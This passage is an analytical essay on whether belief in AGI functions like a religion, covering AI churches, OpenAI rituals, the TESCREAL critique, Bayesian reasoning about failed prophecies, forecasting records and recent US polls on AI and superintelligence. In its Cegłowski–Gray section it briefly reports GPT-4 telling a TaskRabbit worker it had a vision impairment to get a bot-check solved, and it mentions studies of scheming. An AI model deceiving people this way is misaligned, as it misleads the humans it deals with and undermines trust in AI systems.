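Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, looks for the same inheritance in the founders of computing. George Boole, whose algebra of ones and zeros underlies every modern computer, is a good example. After a mystical experience at seventeen, he believed he was uncovering the mind of God. Alan Turing is a bad example. Labowe-Stoll says he did not reject the theological objection to thinking machines, which holds that only people have souls, but Turing wrote that he was "unable to accept any part of this" and answered in religious terms only for the sake of argument. Labowe-Stoll also quotes Turing's suggestion that worried readers might find consolation in the transmigration of souls, but Turing was joking at their expense.

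Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the broadest claim. He writes in Nautilus that if technology is a religion, it has become "the most dominant faith of our time", and he compares looking at his phone a couple of hundred times a day to genuflecting at an altar. If a functional definition of religion is broad enough to count checking a phone as worship, most adults belong to the faith and there is nothing special about believing in AGI.

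Epstein gives a better example in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told him that the Christian resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity were "the same thing". Cannon's belief is religious by any definition, but his belief in God came from Mormonism.

### Jokes, rituals, churches and chatbots

People who call AI a religion often mix strong evidence of belief, such as a church devoted to AI, with much weaker evidence, such as a joke at a party. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, note that religious talk about AI can be serious, ironic, metaphorical or a parody.

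The easiest resemblances to find are in metaphors and jokes. Hinton has said of AI that "it really is godlike", and Altman has called OpenAI's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky", according to National Catholic Reporter. Sceptics use the same language to mock believers. The Independent's collection of quotations, *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, includes Zuckerberg's remark that some people in the industry talk as if "they think they're creating God or something". Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers speak this way, and journalists tend to choose the most striking lines.

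Some of the religious language is both joking and sincere. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), Farrell wrote that AI's enthusiasts and pessimists had split like two religious sects. He counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto, and noted that effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, describes itself as a "meta-religion". The movement's best-known founder posted as Based Beff Jezos, so he was presumably partly joking.

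Roko's basilisk is even harder to classify. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and, according to Epstein, said it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Epstein considers the basilisk more influential than any AI church. It resembles a doctrine of hell, but there is little sign that many people have changed their lives because of it. Farrell reports that Musk and the musician Grimes met through a shared joke about it.

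Most of the evidence for rituals comes from the journalist Karen Hao. She and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Sutskever had led OpenAI's staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party the year before, and had burned a wooden effigy at a retreat for the company's leaders. Hao writes in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that the effigy stood for an AGI that seemed well behaved but turned out to be deceitful, and that Sutskever told his colleagues it was OpenAI's duty to destroy it. On another occasion he talked about building a bunker before releasing AGI. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever and some others believed AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture."

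Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for the book, so these stories deserve to be taken seriously. But they concern one company and mostly Sutskever, who left in 2024, and nobody has published a comparable study of rituals at other labs. The chant is similar to those used at sales conferences. Burning an effigy of a dangerous AI is stranger, but it is closer to a warning than to worship. The remark about the rapture is the best evidence of a religious belief, but it is a colleague's description of Sutskever's views, not his own.

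Actual AI churches exist, but very few people are known to belong to them. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer who had worked at Google, founded Way of the Future in 2015. He told the American tax authorities that it would promote the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". If something was a billion times smarter than the smartest human, he asked Wired, "what else are you going to call it?" Epstein recounts that Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and in 2023 announced a revival that he said involved "a couple thousand people". Aupers mentions several other groups, including Theta Noir and the Turing Church, which he calls loosely organised.

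Some chatbot users have come to believe that they are talking to a divine being or that the chatbot has chosen them for a mission. Rolling Stone collected accounts from their families in 2025, and The Immanent Frame mentions the Spiralists, a loose group trying to awaken a divine consciousness in AI. There is no reliable count of these users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be more than half a million people. But OpenAI wasn't measuring religious belief, and most people with those symptoms don't think a chatbot is a god. Someone could also think so without being ill.

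Milder forms of reverence appear on social media. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied posts by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for example because a video did well or a Lyft driver had a good day. Singler and Eiviler say such posts are relatively few, but they think the phrase means more than thanking the "thrift gods" for a bargain, because algorithms really do help decide who gets a loan or medical treatment.

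### "I still find myself wanting to pray"

Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, confirms in her 2026 Free Press essay *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco area, but she says nobody she has met means it literally. She also disagrees with critics who think AI researchers lost their faith and are now building an idol to replace it. In her view, the work raises old questions about what people are and what comes after death, and researchers can't do it for long without facing them.

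Balwit has been going to churches and synagogues for "communion with that greater, stranger thing", rather than for the community her friends say must be great to have. She prays, although "so far no one has answered". She is also looking for moral guidance, because she helps make decisions with enormous stakes and worries about pride. She has found that many colleagues she admires are also uneasy about being wrong, but she thinks reminders to be humble are harder to find outside religion.

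Her essay counts against a simple version of the functional argument. She already has a close community and work that gives her life a purpose, which is what Durkheim and Tillich looked for. If AGI were her religion, she would have less reason to look for another one. But she is one person with a senior job at a lab, and she says that many of the builders also sense that something is missing but few have the words for it.

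Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Christian meetups for technology workers and quotes Geraci's view that people are returning to church to work out what separates humans from machines. But the Christian share of San Francisco's population is about the same as it was a decade ago, so this may be a change in who talks openly about faith rather than a revival.

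Amodei still resists religious language, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He is criticising the people who were most alarmed about AI in 2023 and 2024, who he thinks demanded extreme action without enough evidence. People on each side of the AI debate seem to see religion more readily in their opponents than in themselves.

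### Religion or TESCREAL?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's team on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres explain belief in AGI differently. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the race to build it to seven overlapping ideologies, most of them avowedly secular. The initials stand for:

- **Transhumanism**, which aims to take people beyond their biological limits.
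- **Extropianism**, an optimistic and mostly libertarian version of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that a technological singularity is coming and can be a good thing.
- **Cosmism**, which in Goertzel's modern version looks forward to minds spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, the movement around Yudkowsky and LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning.
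- **Effective altruism**, which the AI safety community drew on for money and members.
- **Longtermism**, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies inherited the aims of twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve the human stock and decided whose lives were worth less. They also argue that a company can test a system that has a defined job, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything, so they want developers to build narrower tools.

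This account deals with power more directly than Geraci's. Ali criticised Geraci's work on this point in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Geraci and Robinson, Ali objected that Geraci left out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Thelot raises a similar problem by asking who gets to be saved, since most of the people describing the AI paradise are rich Western men.

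The most common objection to the term TESCREAL is that it groups together people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, while Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down will cost lives. Gebru and Torres can answer that the two men disagree about the danger but both hope technology will eventually produce a utopia. That is a fair reply about Yudkowsky, who has wanted a good superintelligence for most of his life, but it works less well for effective altruists who donate money for malaria nets and have no interest in AGI.

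Other critics think the label encourages guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing from the political left in 2023, compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has socialist and feminist branches. Ozy Brennan, in the Asterisk magazine essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, also objected to treating such different groups as one movement.

The acronym is most useful for understanding the early history of AGI, because Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all moved in transhumanist circles in the 1990s or early 2000s. It is much less useful for understanding an engineer who joined Google in 2024 because the work was interesting and well paid. Geraci's comparison can help explain why the promise of a new world appeals to people who have never heard of the Extropians.

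Both accounts could be true of the same person. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. He also wrote the book *Religion Without Revelation*.

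## Does the resemblance to religion count against the belief?

People have predicted the end of the world, or its salvation, for thousands of years. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves because they thought a spacecraft would collect their souls. Nearly every such prediction whose date has passed has been false. If belief in AGI has the same features (a superhuman being, an arrival expected soon, and a choice between paradise and destruction), a sensible person should start out doubting it too.

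This is a reference-class argument, which judges a new claim by the track record of similar ones. It is useful to people who can't assess the technical case for AGI, because they don't have to find a flaw in that case. Sometimes excitement about a claim is enough to prompt the argument. Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious".

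### Visitors in funny robes

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October. He asked the audience to imagine that strangers in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. Someone who takes the "inside view" questions the visitors about their evidence and may be convinced after an hour. Someone who takes the "outside view" notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are in a cult.

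Cegłowski had a personal reason to trust the outside view. In his twenties he often drove home at night through the Vermont forest, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was very easy to persuade. Many believers in superintelligence are extremely clever and can out-argue almost anyone, so losing an argument to them isn't a good reason to agree with them. This is the best point in the talk, since most people who hear about superintelligence can't check the arguments.

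He called the belief "Religion 2.0" and said it let committed atheists have the comforts of faith by imagining that they would build God instead of worshipping one who already existed. He counted four ways superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal, and noted that believers felt great urgency and needed money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounted the talk approvingly ten years later.

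Matthew Gray answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gray accepted that a claim's strange appearance is some evidence against it, but thought this should count for much less once you have heard the arguments. Plenty of people wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Gray also imagined the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody in history could credibly say that, so someone taking the outside view would have dismissed Borlaug along with the cranks who said the same thing.

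Gray is right that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. But he chose examples of people who succeeded. Many others with plans as grand as Borlaug's achieved nothing, and anyone who believed every such plan would have been wrong nearly every time. Gray's reply works best for people who can follow the technical arguments, and less well for someone like the young Cegłowski, who found everything convincing.

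The two men also argued about the technology. Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would also have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Gray replied that people are much easier to persuade than cats, and that an AI could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4, with researchers carrying out some of the steps, got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

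Cegłowski also argued that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that such networks had no part that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. He was largely right about where progress would come from. But AI now speeds up AI research by helping to write the code and run the experiments, as METR found at Anthropic, so a feedback loop doesn't require a network that can modify itself.

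Gray ended with five propositions and said that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two of them were that an AI can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent, and that AI can improve itself in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. A list like this is useful because critics can see which claims to dispute. The second claim is still unproven. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but that is far from showing that AI can double its own abilities in weeks.

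### The AI messiah

The argument reappeared in 2022 on the effective altruism movement's online forum. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, asked readers to imagine a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people prepare well, the man says, they will have heaven on Earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they don't, they will all die or end up in hell. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had the same form, and gave arguments of that form almost no weight because all the earlier ones had been wrong.

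One reader objected that Briggs had picked the wrong reference class. A physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have sounded much the same, as would a doctor warning in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. The reader also cited the Aztecs in 1519. Their priests' prophecies had a terrible record, but a small group of strangers with better technology had landed on the coast and soon destroyed their empire.

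AI belongs to several reference classes, including religious prophecies, new weapons and overhyped inventions, and the method doesn't specify which one to use. Briggs preferred a narrow class of claims about a godlike being that brings either heaven or ruin. Those claims have an awful record, but almost all of them are supernatural, and nobody could inspect the gods in advance. Another reader asked what Briggs would think if prayers to the approaching god already worked, worked better every year, and had made some people billions of dollars.

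Briggs later put the point more carefully, saying that messianic claims about AI were still very likely wrong but that this didn't justify complacency about the technology. People raised in cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may use a story about a messiah to express their hopes and fears about AI. On this view, the story can be badly wrong even though the technology is real.

### How much should a resemblance count?

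Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps answer this. You multiply the odds that a claim is true by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose you give a forecast of AGI within twenty years a 10% chance of being right, which means odds of 1 to 9. You then learn that the forecasters' followers behave like a religious movement. Perhaps 80% of false forecasts of enormous change attract followers like that, and so do 40% of true ones, because real upheavals excite people too. True forecasts would then attract such followers half as often as false ones, so the odds halve to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

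Next, you learn that the same forecasters predicted a series of measurable advances and that most of them arrived on time. Say that this had a 60% chance of happening if AGI really was coming within twenty years, and a 6% chance if it wasn't. The ratio is now ten, and the full calculation is:

1/9 × 40/80 × 60/6 = 10/18

Odds of 10 to 18 are a probability of about 36%. The resemblance halved the odds, but the specific evidence then multiplied them by ten.

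A sceptic could reject the 40% figure. If only 4% of true forecasts attracted a following that looked religious, the resemblance would cut the odds to 180 to 1 against. The same successful predictions would then bring the probability back up to only about 5%. So much of the disagreement is about how often true predictions of enormous change look religious, and too few such predictions have come true to give a firm answer.

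People can also easily count the resemblance twice. Someone who reached the original 10% by thinking about failed prophecies has already allowed for the resemblance and shouldn't lower the number again.

### Does the belief survive every failed prediction?

In an October 2025 article that also circulates as MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, Heaven argued that AGI is a lot like a conspiracy theory, partly because believers can adjust the idea whenever things don't go to plan. This makes it impossible to debunk. When a predicted date for AGI passes, believers make excuses and choose a new one.

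Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, gave Heaven an extreme example. He had studied People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two of the founders, the others generally decided that every death was a kind of suicide, reasoning that an immortal person who died of cancer must have done something wrong.

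Heaven's example from AI is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. Many enthusiasts found it disappointing, but they pushed back their predicted dates for AGI rather than doubting that it was possible. Heaven also quotes an unnamed executive at an AI company who said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, if AGI were any further off, and that there would be no point if it were any closer.

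Other sceptics worry about future excuses. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described current models as "hobbled", meaning their raw abilities were greater than they seemed. If progress stalled, believers could say that companies had deliberately left the models hobbled for safety. That would be a bad sign, because no test result could count against such a claim.

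But moving a predicted date after a disappointment is sometimes reasonable. Someone who hears that the noon train is delayed should expect it later, not decide that there is no train. The enthusiasts who pushed back their dates after GPT-5 were at least responding to evidence. They may even have overreacted, since METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of a little over two hours, which was in line with the existing trend. Fifteen months later, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week.

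Predicted dates have also moved closer. In 2022, AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047. Growiec (2025) reported that the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, was AGI in early 2030. If people changed their forecasts only to excuse missed dates, they would have no reason to move them closer.

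The idea that failed prophecies make believers more fervent comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Her followers expected flying saucers to rescue them before the flood. According to the book, when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, the group decided that its own goodness had saved the world and began eagerly seeking converts.

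*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. When no flood came, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly also found that the researchers had faked psychic messages and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that researchers and paid observers made up a third of the membership. It quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Martin went on channelling aliens for years under the name Sister Thedra.

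Kelly argues that failed prophecies often destroy religious movements, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. The history of AI looks more like Kelly's account than Festinger's. Belief in thinking machines faded during the AI winter and recovered after the technology improved, though rich investors also helped.

### The record so far

Many of the famous early forecasts failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers, but in 2009 they still typed most of it.

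Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and it had not arrived by 2023. But Vinge knew that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and he didn't want his own date to be postponed indefinitely. So he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for machines as intelligent as people and 2045 for the Singularity, haven't passed either.

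Some shorter-range forecasts instead underestimated progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt hired forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for 2025.

In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their odds that an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and by late 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Two of the people most worried about superintelligence had thought the gold-medal result unlikely, which suggests that believers don't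 always expect too much.

These are a few striking cases, and a fair score would have to count every forecast, including forgotten ones. Benchmarks also overstate the models' abilities, as Naam found when comparing METR's chart with real work at OpenAI and Google. Even so, machines have gained general abilities quickly, as the believers expected. It is no longer reasonable to say, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven in 2025, that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is coming.

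In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offered a better kind of objection than the resemblance to religion. He argued that nobody knew how to make AI capable of building cutting-edge computer systems by itself, and that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. The point about coding models is now out of date, but anyone could check it, and readers had a specific reason to change their minds if the models improved.

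### Capable machines and unproven promises

Progress in mathematics and programming is strong evidence that AI can become extremely capable, but much weaker evidence that it will end poverty or kill everyone. We would also see this progress if AI turned out to be a very powerful but fairly ordinary technology, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is much closer to one. It is still above one, because an AI that couldn't program or do research could hardly cure ageing or overthrow a government.

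The case for catastrophe needs further premises, such as Gray's claim that an AI can gain power without gaining benevolence. In 2016 Cegłowski compared worrying about AI risk to string theory, because nobody could test the ideas by experiment, and Gray agreed that this was a huge problem. Researchers can now run experiments on real models, including the disputed studies of scheming, but these show only how today's systems behave under test conditions. The case for paradise depends on politics as well as technology, because a drug that an AI invents still has to reach people who can't pay for it.

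Heaven is therefore right about part of the belief. His criticism applies best to promises of salvation, which usually have no deadline. Critics of deep hype also point out this weakness. Heaven said that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory and that he didn't want to dismiss the field's real results.

The resemblance to religion is also more useful for judging believers than machines. Cegłowski asked what kind of person this belief turns you into. He argued that if trillions of future lives are at stake, working on anything else seems irrational, and even a tiny chance of saving them can justify strange behaviour. He compared this with life under communism, when people were told that ordinary comforts would have to wait until somebody had fixed the world. He also thought the belief encouraged a few rich men to see themselves as Batman.

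In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the religion scholar Russell Johnson writes that some Christians find predictions of the end times reassuring, because the destruction would prove God's power and they believe they are on God's side. Johnson thinks warnings about AI can have a similar effect on the people building it, making them more convinced that it is powerful and that it needs to be in the right hands, which they take to be their own. This could happen whether or not the warnings were true.

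Gray replied to this kind of criticism that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security based on their opinion of the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Gray is right about the budget, but Szilard's temperament would have mattered a great deal if he had asked to keep the bombs himself.

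## What does the public think of AI's pace and of superintelligence?

So far, the debate about AGI has mostly been among people who build, fund, study or fear it, but pollsters now ask the public about AI every few weeks. American polls consistently show that most people think AI is developing too fast. Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence, so there is much less evidence of what the public thinks about it.

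### Is AI moving too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

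Other pollsters had asked almost the same question earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and YouGov, which polls for The Economist, asked twice in late spring.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
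| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

Three of the four polls give nearly the same share for "too fast", but they differ in how many people had an opinion. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the other three answers. Among people with an opinion, "too fast" gets 75% in Pew's poll, 74% in YouGov's second one and 65% in AP-NORC's. The gap may exist because people with no strong view settle for "about right" when they have to choose, or because opinion softened a little between spring and autumn. These figures can't show which explanation is right.

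The pollsters also find their respondents differently. NORC and Pew pick addresses at random and invite the people who live there, which gives nearly every household a chance of selection. YouGov uses volunteers who join its online panel for small payments, and adjusts the results to match the population. These volunteers were no happier about AI's pace, though people who join online panels might be expected to be keener on technology than most. YouGov's two polls, taken three weeks apart, differ by six points. YouGov calls the two questions only "similar", so both wording and chance may explain part of the gap.

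Quinnipiac University got a lower figure because it asked how AI's pace compared with what people had expected. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,397 adults interviewed by phone from March 19 to 23, 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected and 38% said about as fast. Someone who had always expected AI to advance quickly, and dreaded it, would be in the 38%.

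By the time of the AP-NORC poll, leaders of frontier labs had called for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed one. The overall share of people who said AI was advancing too quickly hardly changed, but the gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's second poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures four months later were 76% and 54%. Republicans may have been following Trump, but the comparison is weak evidence of this because the two pollsters offered different answer options.

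People who say AI is moving "too fast" might want a short delay, stricter testing or a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

People also don't have much confidence in whoever would slow AI down. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders she was frustrated with Trump for letting the companies do whatever they wanted, and didn't think the Democrats would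 do better.

### More harm than good?

Polls on whether AI is good or bad seem to contradict each other. In Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society in a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from October 9 to 13. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that 57% said AI's costs outweigh its benefits in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters.

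The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup let people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. The other three polls gave people two sides to choose from. Many of that 52% would presumably have leaned towards harm if they had faced the same choice.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The "cooling" therefore returned opinion among adults as a whole to about its 2023 level.

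Pew Research Center (2026) found a different pattern. Since 2021, it has asked whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. This rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026. The two trends are compatible, because a person could go from thinking AI does equal harm and good to thinking it does more harm, and have been more concerned than excited the whole time.

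Expectations about jobs have worsened in every poll series. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. In Pew's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%. In Quinnipiac's, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months.

Young adults have recently become more likely than the public as a whole to think AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 30% of Gallup's respondents aged 18 to 29 thought so, ten points below the national figure. In 2026, 47% did, eight points above it. The share of young adults with no trust at all that businesses will use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% to 41% in one year.

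Other polls mostly find that younger adults are more negative about AI than older adults. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60.

YouGov seems to disagree, since it found adults under 45 more hopeful than older ones about what AI would do for them personally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 11% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, compared with 21% of those aged 30 to 49. The age groups may explain the difference, because YouGov's "under 45" combines the gloomiest adults with some of the more hopeful ones.

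Young people are not the most pessimistic on every question, though. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%, but in Gallup's poll young adults were slightly less likely than average to expect this, even after a 13-point rise. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults in May, also found younger people a little less pessimistic about jobs. Young people's pessimism about AI may not be growing steadily, either. The share of Annenberg's youngest group who expected AI to harm the country was 53% in late winter and 47% by summer, but the group had only a little over 200 people, so either figure could be several points off.

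### What do people think about superintelligence?

All these questions are about "AI", which most respondents probably take to mean chatbots, image generators and the tools their employers have recently introduced. The Future of Life Institute asked about something closer to what the labs say they are building. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking its questions.

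The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI "until it is proven safe and controllable" or never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents were slightly less wary of expert-level AI, which 17% never wanted and another 40% wanted to halt until it was proven safe.

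The institute campaigns on this issue. It organised the 2023 letter asking labs to pause, and three days after publishing these results it released a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support. Its account of the survey also favours its position. It writes that "the majority" expect expert-level AI imminently, but the figure it gives is 49%.

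A campaigner can still run an honest poll, and the bigger problem here is the phrase "until it is proven safe". Hardly anybody wants dangerous machines that nobody can control, so the answer is easy to agree with. The phrase is also vague, because researchers have no accepted way to prove that a superintelligence would be safe. The 64% may include people who had in mind a few months of testing, like a drug trial, and others who had in mind a ban lasting decades.

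*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for the finding. It analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023 that asked Americans about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI, and found broad support for regulation. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government more wanted more regulation, while those who trusted AI companies wanted less. The study can't show whether trusting the companies makes people oppose rules or the reverse. Since distrust of government went with less support for restrictions, the public's low opinion of politicians looks like an obstacle for campaigners, though not a large one so far, as 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

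Far fewer people accept the strongest claim about superintelligence. When YouGov asked people whether they agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The statement was adapted from Yudkowsky, whom YouGov did not name.

In the ABC News poll, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. It is easier to agree that the risk is high than that extinction is certain, but about as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%). It is hard to know how literally to take this, because only 15% of the same respondents said AI was "extremely bad" for them personally. More than half of those who saw a high risk of extinction must therefore have chosen a milder answer for themselves. They may have been thinking of their lives today, or may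 have chosen "high risk" just to express alarm.

### How firm are these opinions?

People will answer questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

Opinions about AI in general are more stable than that. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and again in the summer, and measured the correlation between their answers. It would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if people's first answers didn't help predict their second. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI will be good or bad for the country, so these opinions were about as stable as people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, which had a correlation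 of 0.66.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test for superintelligence, and there are reasons to expect a lower figure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. YouGov found that only 17% thought AI could already reason better than people, while 43% thought it was worse. Most respondents would have had to imagine superintelligence from a sentence or two, perhaps drawing on films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* when he talked to Ortutay and Sanders about AI.

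For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults in March and April answering open questions, without a list of answers to choose from. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed". Most knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. A few said, unprompted, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

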